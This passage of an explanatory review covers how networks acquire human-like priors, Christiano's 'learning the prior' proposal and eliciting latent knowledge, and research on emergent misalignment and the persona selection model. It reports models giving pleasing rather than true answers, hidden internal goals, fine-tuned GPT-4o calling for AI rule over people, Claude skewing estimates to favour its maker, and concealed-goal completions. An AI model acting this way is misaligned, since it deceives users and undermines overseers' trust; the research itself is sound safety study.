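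It takes little information to specify such a bias. The program that generated all the formal languages is a 21-kilobyte file, whereas pretraining datasets are usually hundreds of gigabytes. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made small transformers learn particular kinds of text better by transferring 128 numbers that shape how signals pass through the network. Most of what a language model absorbs from human text may therefore have little to do with how people generalize.

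### Did the network learn a prior?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether meta-training teaches networks to expect simple languages. If it does, meta-training on complex languages should teach them the wrong expectation. The study used 5,000 formal languages whose descriptions ranged evenly from short to long, and meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. Both groups then learned new languages much better than networks without meta-training, and neither group did noticeably better than the other.

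Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on one language at a time, reassigning its symbols at random in each episode so that the network couldn't memorize them. A single language could help as much as all 5,000 if it was of a suitable kind, even though a learner whose prior puts all its weight on one language should be very bad at learning others. One suitable language contained strings of n a's, n b's and n c's, such as "aabbcc". Languages that a learner can follow without counting, such as repetitions of a pair of brackets, gave little or no consistent benefit.

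They argue that the suitable languages force a network to develop useful mechanisms. To end "aaabbb" in the right place, a network has to track how many a's it has read, and LSTMs can do this with an internal counter. Meta-training would leave a counter in the starting weights for later training to use. To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with GRUs, a similar kind of recurrent network that earlier work had found unable to count in this way. The GRUs did not benefit from the same meta-training.

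This is good evidence against a distilled preference for simplicity, though it isn't conclusive. Goodale and colleagues didn't look inside the LSTMs for a counter. They tested the networks on nine languages of their own instead of Yang and Piantadosi's 56, and counting helps with several of the nine. Even the networks with the best meta-training failed to master languages in which the second half of a string copies the first, which require more than a counter.

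A network with a ready-made counter still has an inductive bias, because it tends to learn counting rules rather than other rules that fit the same strings. Goodale and colleagues dispute that this bias is the one in the prior. Their account resembles the earlier argument that pretrained networks tend to learn rules built from features they already represent. They suggest that this account may also explain why pretraining on artificial brackets helps networks learn human languages.

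Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object to calling the result a prior at all. A Bayesian learner that looks for the most probable hypothesis h, given data D, maximizes

log P(D | h) + log P(h)

The second term is the prior, which applies throughout the learner's search. After meta-training, the network minimizes only its error on the data, which corresponds to the first term. Its starting weights affect where the search begins but don't prevent it from reaching a bad solution.

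This difference should show up with longer training. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each test language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data when there were 10 or more strings. Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks for 55 passes in total. As the network memorized its examples, its error on the training strings kept falling, but its error on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings. A Bayesian learner would normally not get worse with more computing time.

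One could answer that stopping early is part of the method. A network that takes only a few steps stays close to its starting weights, which might act as a prior. Well and colleagues reply that the mathematical result behind this idea depends on assumptions, such as a linear model, that don't hold here. They add that the resulting prior need not match the one the researchers wrote, and that MAML doesn't determine when to stop.

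The same concern applies to language models. Any preferences a model has after pretraining are also encoded in the weights fine-tuning starts from, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing specific to preserve them. A human-like bias could therefore influence a short fine-tuning run but fade during a long one.

Well and colleagues also question the F-score, because a network can do well on a language's 25 most probable strings without learning its rule. They retrained the network on strings of n a's followed by n b's and checked, for every n up to 1,000, whether it correctly predicted where the string ended.

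| Strings in training | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

A learner that had found the rule would succeed at every length, as Yang and Piantadosi's learner does. The network predicted the end of the string too early, and the error grew with n. More examples made little difference, so the problem was probably inexact counting and not just too little data.

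The failures occur on very rare strings. In this language each extra pair of letters has a probability of two thirds, so only about one string in five million, or (2/3)³⁸, has more than 38 pairs. The network also counted up to 51 after seeing nothing longer than 4. It had clearly learned a strong bias towards counting, though not the exact rule. McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on an earlier version of the comment but don't appear to have published a reply.

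### Logical concepts and Shepard's six types

The prior over formal languages was a reasonable guess about what helps with language, not a measurement of human preferences. Psychologists know more about how people learn logical concepts, so priors over these concepts can be compared more closely with human learning. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) took its prior from Rational Rules, a 2008 model by the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman and colleagues. This model joins features with "and" and the resulting groups with "or", and makes short combinations more probable, much like the language-of-thought model for "wudsy".

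Marinescu and colleagues sampled 10,000 concepts about objects with four yes-or-no features and meta-trained a simple network on them with MAML. They deliberately mislabeled each example with probability e^(−b)/(1 + e^(−b)), which is 27% for b = 1 and about 0.03% for b = 8.

They then repeated a classic experiment. Learners see nine labelled objects, five in category A and four in category B, and then classify all 16 possible objects. Calling an object A whenever its first feature is 0 gets seven of the nine right, and a more complicated rule gets all nine. People's answers suggest that they use a mixture of such rules. People put the unfamiliar object 0000 in category A 82% of the time, and the meta-trained network gave category A a probability of 84%. For 1111, which learners had seen labelled B, people chose A 15% of the time and the network gave it a probability of 14%.

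Across the 16 objects, the network explained 95% of the variation in people's answers, and Rational Rules explained 98%. The same network without meta-training explained none of it, because it gave every object a probability of 52%. It is a weak control because it had learned almost nothing from nine examples. The comparison therefore shows that the network needed some prior, but doesn't show whether a different one would also have worked.

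The six concepts that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied in 1961 are better for distinguishing priors. Each concept divides eight objects, which are black or white, triangles or squares, and small or large, into two categories of four. There are only six ways to do this if divisions that differ only by swapping features or their values count as the same.

| Type | Example of a category | How a learner could describe it |
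|---|---|---|
| I | All the black objects | One feature decides |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | Two features decide together, and size doesn't matter |
| III | Black objects except the large square, plus the large white triangle | A rule about colour with two exceptions |
| IV | Black objects except the large square, plus the small white triangle | At least two of "black", "triangle" and "small" |
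| V | Black objects except the large square, plus the large white square | A rule about colour with two exceptions |
| VI | Small black triangle, large black square, large white triangle, small white square | Changing any one feature changes the category |

People find type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and finally type VI. A learner that adds up the evidence from separate features should find type II harder than types III, IV and V, because no single feature helps with type II, while colour alone gives the right answer for six of the eight objects in each of the other three. People find type II easier, presumably because they look for a short rule and are willing to ignore size.

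The meta-trained network matched the human order of difficulty in most versions of the experiment. When its training labels had been very noisy (b = 1 or 2), type II was harder for it than type III, which is also true of Rational Rules at b = 1. A prior written by psychologists can therefore give a network a recognizably human preference that simpler learners lack.

Such a prior may still only approximate the human one. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) measured the difference in tasks that included Tenenbaum's number game, where learners see a few numbers and judge which others the same program would produce. The researchers trained a transformer on 100,000 tasks sampled from a Bayesian model of the game, then fine-tuned it on people's answers. The table compares predictions with people's answers for 51 sets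 of numbers held out from training.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.66 |
| Transformer trained on the Bayesian model's tasks | 0.65 |
| Transformer trained on people's answers alone | 0.54 |
| Transformer trained on both | 0.81 |

The transformer trained on the Bayesian model's tasks matched that model with a correlation of 0.997. This shows that distillation can closely reproduce a Bayesian learner, at least over the 5,084 hypotheses in this game. The transformer didn't use MAML and learns each new task in context, so the objection that longer training gradually weakens the prior doesn't apply to it.

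Matching the Bayesian model was not enough to make the transformer answer like people. After seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", a rule that most people overlook. Fine-tuning on human answers made the transformer rely more on whether numbers are odd or even and on their last digit. The fully trained transformer also best predicted people's answers on Shepard's concepts and on the "wudsy" data from Loo and colleagues. As in their experiment, much of the human pattern appeared only after training on human answers.

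### Tasks written by a language model

In all of these experiments, researchers wrote the prior. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, had Anthropic's Claude 2 write the tasks instead. They asked it to name two real-world categories, such as healthy and unhealthy food, and three features, such as sodium, fat and protein. They then asked for 100 examples, such as "250, 15, 20, healthy". This gave them about 10,000 tasks with three features, and they made similar collections with four and six.

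They trained a small transformer on these tasks to predict each label from the examples before it. It started from random weights and received only numbers, not the words "sodium" or "healthy", so anything human-like in its behaviour had to come from its design or from statistical patterns in the tasks. For comparison, they trained the same kind of transformer on artificial tasks in which a weighted sum of random features decided the category.

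Claude's tasks resembled 28 real datasets. A simple statistical classifier levelled off at about 75% accuracy on both, compared with nearly 100% on the artificial tasks. In both, features often rose and fell together, and a few features provided most of the information needed to classify items. Most of the tasks were also linear, meaning that adding up the evidence from separate features worked well.

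The table shows average error rates on Shepard's six types. The human figures come from a 1994 repetition of the experiment.

| Learner | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| Transformer trained on Claude's tasks | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Transformer trained on artificial tasks | 6.9% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 42.0% |

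The transformer trained on Claude's tasks was much closer to people in how many mistakes it made. Jagadish and colleagues had adjusted how decisively each transformer answered so that its errors matched people's as closely as possible, but training on the artificial tasks still gave a poor match.

From easiest to hardest, the order of the types was I, IV, III, V, II and VI for both the transformer trained on Claude's tasks and the one trained on artificial tasks. Training on Claude's tasks made type II much easier, but didn't make it the second easiest, as it is for people. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* that the transformer's learning curves follow the human order, but the 2024 averages don't support this for type II. Type II probably stayed relatively hard because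 most of Claude's tasks were linear, so they rewarded adding up evidence more than looking for a rule about two features.

Other comparisons were more favourable to the transformer trained on Claude's tasks. In a repetition of Shepard's experiment with 96 adults and the first four types, it was the best-fitting model for an estimated 43% of participants, compared with 41% for an older Bayesian model of categorization and 10% for the transformer trained on artificial tasks.

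A second experiment tested whether learners classify a new object by comparing it with an average member of each category, called a prototype, or with particular objects they remember. People began with prototypes and came to rely more on remembered objects. The transformer trained on Claude's tasks shifted in the same direction, but sooner, while the one trained on artificial tasks did not. In a third experiment, the transformer trained on Claude's tasks usually chose the same category as people did for six of seven unfamiliar objects and showed no clear preference for the seventh.

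The 2025 article extends the method to functions and decisions. For functions, Claude wrote pairs of numbers such as calorie intake and weight. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, and these mostly rose and passed close to zero. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky's chains showed a similar preference in human learners. A transformer trained on Claude's pairs learned rising lines with an average error of 0.53, compared with 0.93 for falling ones. It also matched the curves that people drew through scatter plots better than a transformer with a hand-written prior did, especially beyond the range of the plotted points (an error of 0.022 against 0.042).

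In the decision experiments, people chose which of two options would score higher on a hidden measure and learned from feedback. The transformer trained on Claude's tasks best explained the choices of an estimated 73% of people when the options had two attributes, and 63% when they had four. It also matched people in when it relied on a single attribute and when it weighed all of them equally. But the researchers had asked Claude for tasks with ranked attributes in one condition and positively related attributes in another, so this match is weak evidence of what text contains by default.

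### What Claude's tasks reveal about text

Claude 2 could write tasks that made another network learn more like people, but it didn't learn that way itself. When Jagadish and colleagues described the objects in Shepard's experiment to it in words, it made almost no mistakes on most types after three blocks of 16 trials. It also had more trouble with type II than with types III, IV and V. Overall, it predicted people's choices less well than the small transformer did. Some of the mismatch arose because Claude made fewer errors than people, which could reflect better memory rather than a different bias. Better memory is a less likely explanation for its trouble with type II.

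Human text therefore seems to contain regularities from which a network can learn some human-like preferences, but a model trained on that text doesn't necessarily apply those preferences to a new problem. In this experiment, the network learned them from the regularities through meta-learning. Claude 2 dates from 2023 and had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the same was true of the model right after pretraining, or is true of later models.

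It is also unclear whether the regularities reflect how people think or how the world works. The researchers asked Claude for true values, not people's guesses. Heavier people do tend to eat more, and someone may expect rising lines after seeing many such relationships. The transformer trained on Claude's tasks also averaged 70.95% accuracy on real datasets, slightly ahead of the 70.51% for TabPFN, a much larger network built for such data. This result would be expected if the tasks mainly carried accurate information about the world.

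The content of the tasks also depends on which model writes them. In a small preliminary test, GPT-4 mostly wrote computer code that drew the features at random and applied simple rules, such as whether two features added up to more than the third. These tasks had much the same statistics as the artificial ones. GPT-4's training data surely also included text about sodium and healthy food, so training on text that contains a useful prior doesn't guarantee that a given prompt will elicit it. Jagadish and colleagues also found that the tasks were skewed towards the United States and other Western countries, so any prior in them may match some people's priors better than others'.

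A direct way to separate the influence of people from that of the world would be to meta-train one transformer on tasks written by a language model and another on measurements that no person had selected or described, then compare both with people. Jagadish and colleagues considered the real datasets in their benchmark too few for meta-training. If a larger collection produced an equally human-like learner, the text would have been only a convenient source of information about the world.

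## Using human judgement in place of the network's own prior

Distillation by meta-learning can only give a network a prior that someone has turned into a program or a set of tasks. Nobody has done that for most of what people find plausible about dogs, wars or the economy. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed asking people for these judgements directly and using networks only to imitate them. He explained in the essay "Better priors as a safety problem" why a network's own prior might be dangerous, and described a way to avoid that danger in "Learning the prior".

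### Why the wrong prior might be dangerous

Christiano thought that the solution with the smallest weights, or the one easiest for the optimizer to find, would be far from what a person would believe after seeing the same examples. One result is that networks need more data than they should. If that were the only effect, safe and unsafe systems would both need the extra data, and it would be an inefficiency rather than a safety problem.

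Christiano's first safety concern was about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a plan will leave people better off in fifty years. A model could give its best estimate, or whatever answer would look best to its trainers. Both policies may score perfectly on the questions that trainers can check. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 review of the proposal, explains why Christiano expected networks to favour the second policy. The second may be simpler because it only requires predicting how people will react, while the first requires translating whatever the model has learned into terms people understand.

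The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2021) that errors in the training answers add to the problem. If trainers label 1% of questions wrongly, a model that reports the truth loses marks on that 1%, while one that predicts the trainers' answers loses none.

Christiano also worried that a system meant to serve people's long-term interests would be at a competitive disadvantage. It needs to know which plans serve those interests, and it may have no reliable way to get that information out of its own model. A system that pursues something easy to measure, such as money in an account, can use everything it has learned.

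Christiano's other safety concern was that a network might contain a second learner with a better prior than the network's own. He illustrated this with a programming language in which every character has to be written ten times, so a 100-character program takes 1,000 characters. A 20-character interpreter for a normal language would take 200 characters, and the program could then be written normally, for a total of 300. If shorter programs are more probable, the most likely explanation of some data will include the interpreter, which brings its own prior. Christiano feared that a network could similarly learn an internal reasoner that predicts well only as a means to some other goal, and whose answers might be good only as long as someone could check them.

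The programming example shows that a prior can favour such indirect solutions, but not that ordinary training would find one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that even without an internal reasoner, training on examples of human values might produce a simplistic and dangerous substitute for them, because in some Bayesian models a simpler hypothesis can beat a more accurate but complex one.

### Learning the prior, step by step

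Suppose D is a set of questions with known answers and D* is a set of new questions of a somewhat different kind. If D were short, a person could read it and use what they learned to answer the questions in D*. If D* were too long for one person to answer, they could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to imitate their answers. But D may contain billions of examples, too many for anyone to read.

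Christiano's solution is to search for a body of background claims, z, that captures the lessons of D. It might contain rules of thumb, estimates of important quantities and ways to extrapolate trends. The best z is the one that maximizes

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is the probability people give to the claims in z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the known answer y to question x if they assume z is true. The sum runs over every question and answer in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying both the prior and the likelihood. Adding the terms assumes that, once z is fixed, learning the answer to one question doesn't change the probability people give to the answer to another.

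People can't make billions of judgements, so networks learn to imitate the ones they do make. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, usually by comparing two at a time, and a network learns to predict their judgements.
2. People say how likely various answers to questions in D are, assuming that a given z is true. Another network learns to predict these judgements too.
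3. A search uses the two networks to find the z with the highest total score. As it reaches new kinds of z, people judge some of those as well, and the networks train on the new judgements.
4. People use the winning z to answer a random sample of questions from D*. A final network learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

In the last step, the network is trained on questions from the same population as those it will answer. With a large enough sample, its own preferences among rules should have little effect on its average accuracy. People use z to make the riskier move from D to D*.

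A network that performs well on average can still occasionally give a catastrophic answer. Suppose the final network learns from 10,000 human answers and then answers 100,000 more questions, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that any given answer is catastrophic. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted that other methods would have to deal with failures like this.

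### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new photographs some huskies are on grass. The people who label the photographs know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds, and no guidebook exists.

The labelled photographs fit both "huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" and "a picture with a white lower half shows a husky". Ordinary training may produce the second rule, which relies on snow and misclassifies a husky on grass. In Barnes's version, z is a written guide to the breeds. People who know anything about dogs will find a guide that describes the animal more plausible than one that describes the ground.

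The table uses invented numbers to score three possible guides on 1,000 labelled photographs. The third column shows the typical probability that people using each guide give to the correct label. Scores use natural logarithms, and a higher total is better.

| Guide's description of a husky | People's prior for the guide | Probability of the correct label | Prior score | Data score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
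| Large, fluffy and wolf-like | 0.01 | 0.95 | −4.6 | −51.3 | −55.9 |
| Any dog in a picture with a white lower half | 0.00001 | 0.95 | −11.5 | −51.3 | −62.8 |
| Small and short-haired | 0.01 | 0.90 | −4.6 | −105.4 | −110.0 |

The data rule out the third guide, and the human prior determines the choice between the other two, as it did between green and grue. A person who reads the chosen guide will call a husky on grass a husky, and the final network learns from answers like that.

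A weakness of this approach is that the human prior is decisive only when the guides fit the data almost equally well. In the same example, if the guide about snow raised the typical probability of a correct label from 95% to 95.7%, it would win despite its tiny prior, because the small gain adds up over 1,000 photographs. Such a gain is plausible, since snow is easier to spot than a resemblance to a wolf.

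Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked how Barnes's method differed from the simpler approach of training a network to predict the labels and explain itself, and penalizing it for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing in that approach would make the network's explanation match how it actually reached its answers. In imitative generalization, people have to use z to make predictions, so the quality of those predictions tests z.

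### Objections to the human prior

Ngo also objected that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to fairly simple statements, which he considers the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that science mostly adds evidence, and that scientists still rely on a prior when they prefer simple, elegant theories to the countless others that fit the evidence. People could also adopt the network's prior wherever they judged it better than their own.

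That reply assumes that people can tell when the network's prior is better. GPT-4's guesses about the reigns of pharaohs were more realistic than people's, but people who thought their own estimates were sensible would have had no reason to defer to it. Human priors are more trustworthy for choosing between a dog and the snow under it than for choosing between theories of protein folding.

The size of z is a more basic difficulty. Writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text. A person answering one question might need to read only a few relevant passages, perhaps with AI systems debating which ones matter. But to judge P(z), people have to assess all the claims together. A thousand independent claims that are each 99% likely have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of all being true.

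Real claims overlap, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer, and checking them in small groups may not fix this. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates the problem with a four-sided die. The table shows one way to construct such a case.

| Three claims about the roll | Chance that any one is true | Chance that any two are both true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|
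| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Someone who checked the claims one at a time and in pairs would find no difference between the two sets, even though the claims in the second can't all be true. Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, hoped that some limit on how claims depend on one another would make the problem manageable. His own example shows why a simple limit is unlikely. One can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through many small changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, so there is no natural place to divide the series.

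Instead of text, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People could then run the network without reading everything it had learned. But if a note called a snow detector a "husky detector", people using it would label the training photographs just as well as with a correct note. To catch the mistake, they would have to notice that signals for ears, fur and tails had no effect on the detector. Judging z would then require a good understanding of the network's internal workings, which is a major unsolved problem.

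A plausible z can also be false. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* warns that a description can seem right to a person in many ways yet have little to do with the truth. Searching for z makes this worse because the search favours whatever scores well with human judges. Checking z against the known answers can catch some false claims, but not those that affect only the new questions. In the AXRP interview, Barnes gave an extreme case in which z just tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. This would work perfectly on the training data, but people would again be relying on the network's own prior.

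### What became of the proposal

Barnes called imitative generalization a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and said in the interview that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work. Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, described a case where the method would fail even if the search for z worked perfectly.

In the example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people want to know whether the diamond is still there. Imitative generalization would search for the account of the world that best helps people predict what the cameras will show. That account might describe only atoms, or something stranger, and never mention diamonds. People using it could predict the video but not tell whether someone had stolen the diamond. Christiano's interest therefore moved to "ontology identification", the problem of matching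 the concepts in a model's account of the world to human ones.

By 2022 both Christiano and Irving expected z to look much like the weights of an ordinary network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether to give up on the idea and study such networks directly, and leaves the question open. It also doubts that imitation would remove the danger of hidden goals, since a network could copy human answers to serve such a goal. None of these works reports a test of the full method. Forum writers were still linking to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* in June 2026, in one case in a discussion of prompt optimization, which searches for written instructions that make a model perform well, much as Christiano's method would search for a z that helps people.

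### Whether pretraining weakens the premise

Christiano assumed that a network's inductive biases come mainly from its design and optimizer. Pretraining on human text can change those biases, as it did when RoBERTa came to favour rules about grammar. A modern model trained on text about huskies should also be less likely to confuse them with snow, so Barnes's example is less worrying than it was in 2021.

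The change is only partial. In 2025, o3 still solved some grid puzzles with rules the designers hadn't intended. *Eliciting latent knowledge* says that language models may think mostly in human concepts, but that some of their thinking may be quite alien and may become harder to understand as they surpass people.

Pretraining does less to address Christiano's concern about questions that nobody can check, and could make the problem worse. A model that predicts human writing well has already learned a lot about what people find convincing, and it could use that knowledge to give pleasing answers instead of true ones.

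Pretrained models could make Christiano's method less labor-intensive by replacing the human judges. A language model could rate thousands of candidates for z and apply each one to the known questions. But a network's prior would then determine the choice of z again, unless people had first checked that the model judged plausibility as they do, including on subjects they find hard to judge themselves.

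## Character traits: whether models extend training the way people would expect

Developers who train an assistant on examples of good conduct have the same problem as someone who trains a network to recognize huskies, because the examples fit more than one rule. Suppose that in every example a user points out a mistake and the assistant admits it. The examples fit "be honest", but also "agree with the user" and "say whatever earns a high score". The rules lead to different responses when a user objects to a correct answer. A person would probably take the examples as a lesson in honesty, and developers usually count on the model to do the same.

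Training on bad conduct is just as ambiguous. A model trained to write insecure code could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or it could learn to be malicious.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant writes code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o essentially never did. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behavior *emergent misalignment*.

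Two controls help to explain the effect. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes them, it did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but framed as educational. In the educational version, the user asks for flawed code for a reason such as teaching a class about security. The assistant's code has the same kinds of flaws in both insecure versions, but the apparent reason for writing them differs, so the flaws alone can't have made the model hostile.

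The 20% figure may depend on the test prompts as well as the model. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer prompts substantially change how much misalignment the standard test detects. The comparison with the controls is more reliable than the rate itself because all the models answered the same questions.

Few people would have expected this result. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey.

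### Why training finds the broad rule

The narrow rule fits the training examples too, so something must make the broad one easier to learn. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training models to follow each rule and comparing them. To teach the narrow rule, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and penalized any change in how the models answered questions on other subjects (described in an earlier account of the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*). These models gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment.

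A network can therefore represent the narrow rule but isn't biased towards it. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution was more efficient, meaning that a change of a given size to the model reduced training error more. It was also more stable, because small disturbances to the change did less damage.

A commenter on the earlier post suggested why a broad rule might even fit the training examples better. A narrow rule needs a kind of switch that detects medical questions, and the switch will sometimes fail. Training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so rare failures can be very costly. Suppose that both rules normally give the training answer a probability of 0.9, for an error of 0.105. If the narrow rule's switch fails once in a hundred times and the probability then falls to 0.0001, its average error is

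0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 9.21 = 0.196

That is nearly twice the error of a rule with no switch. This is a guess about the mechanism, but it fits the earlier point that training tends to produce rules built from features a network already has. If a model has an internal signal for malice, training only has to strengthen it, whereas the narrow rule also requires a reliable way to confine that signal to one subject.

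Changing the learning rate schedule doesn't seem to help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 schedules on one model and one subject, and none made the model better aligned in general without raising training error above the usual level. But efficiency doesn't explain why insecure code and hostility towards people are linked inside a network.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) trace the connection to pretraining in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict a novel or an argument on a forum, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want and believe, so it learns to simulate many *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems from stories. In their view, post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and most of what a chatbot does follows from that character's traits.

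A simple way to predict how training will generalize is to ask, for each training example, what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who secretly adds security flaws to a stranger's code is more likely than most people to wish others harm, so a model trained to do this becomes more hostile in general.

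We can make this precise by treating fine-tuning as Bayesian updating on who the Assistant is. The table uses invented numbers for three possible characters. The top row gives their starting probabilities. The characters would insert an unrequested flaw in 1%, 30% and 50% of their replies, respectively.

| Insecure replies in training | Careful and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
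| 0 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 39% | 61% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it. The likelihoods would then be about equal and the probabilities would stay close to those in the top row, which matches the result of the educational control. Developers now use this effect deliberately in *inoculation prompting*. They rewrite training prompts to ask for an undesirable behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer counts as evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

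The calculation also casts doubt on the literal Bayesian version. After thousands of replies containing insecure code, the probability of the honest character should have fallen to almost zero, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions. This could be because a malicious character was hiding its malice, or because the model was still simulating several characters. Marks and colleagues themselves think treating fine-tuning as pure Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong.

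They cite several other results that fit the model:

- A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant were living in the 19th century.
- Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.
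- A signal inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.
- An internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

The last two are the most informative about pretraining, because they connect the finished assistant's behaviour to something that was there earlier. But Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find too many signals left over from pretraining, since these may be easier for researchers to interpret than signals learned later.

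A more direct test is to change the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues did this in 2026 by including more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well, and that the assistants they later made from these models behaved correspondingly worse or better. This is close to the control that most of the experiments on categories and causal reasoning lacked. It shows that what people write about AI can affect how an AI behaves, but not that the model adopted the writers' own way of generalizing.

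Narrow training in good behaviour may also have broad effects, a possibility that Qureshi calls "emergent alignment" in the introduction to an interview with Evans. The same introduction describes a bias that people would recognize in an employee, and that developers presumably did not want. Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when a user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, the company that makes it, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

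### What the persona model leaves open

Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any character. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and strings of apparent nonsense can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare these failures to a novelist making a character say something false because the novelist doesn't know better. That is plausible for arithmetic, but if every strange answer can count as a poor performance of a normal character, it is hard to say what would refute the idea that models play characters.

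A coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of this view, in which post-training changes only how the model writes the Assistant. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model gave each result a probability of about 50% across variations of the test. The model was continuing the user's message, so post-training had also changed how it writes text that isn't the Assistant's.

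Marks and colleagues set out a range of explanations. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own, and the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. At the other, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. Between these, it might have a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve something none of them wants. For example, a network trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its denial would mislead the user even though neither character had lied.

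They are unsure which view is right, and expect that much longer post-training could make the persona model less accurate. They say they did not notice it becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

### Sharing a human bias or predicting a character

Emergent misalignment resembles the human tendency to infer character from conduct, but people do this when judging others, not when learning. A customer who catches a mechanic loosening a bolt will stop trusting the mechanic with the bill. But a student who spends a week writing flawed code for an exercise doesn't usually come to want power over humanity, even if nobody explains the purpose of the exercise. The fine-tuned model instead began to act like the kind of person an observer might take the student to be.

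The persona model begins with predicting human preferences, which this report earlier distinguished from reproducing or sharing them. The network has learned which traits occur together in the people and characters in its training text. Fine-tuning turns this knowledge into an inductive bias that guides its behavior in new situations. The bias is human in that it follows human ideas about which traits belong together, but it may differ from the bias of a human learner given the same lessons.

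The ideas a model picks up from pretraining text may also be wrong or come from fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with words about concealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. A model can extend its training as its pretraining text would suggest and still behave in a way that no developer would choose.

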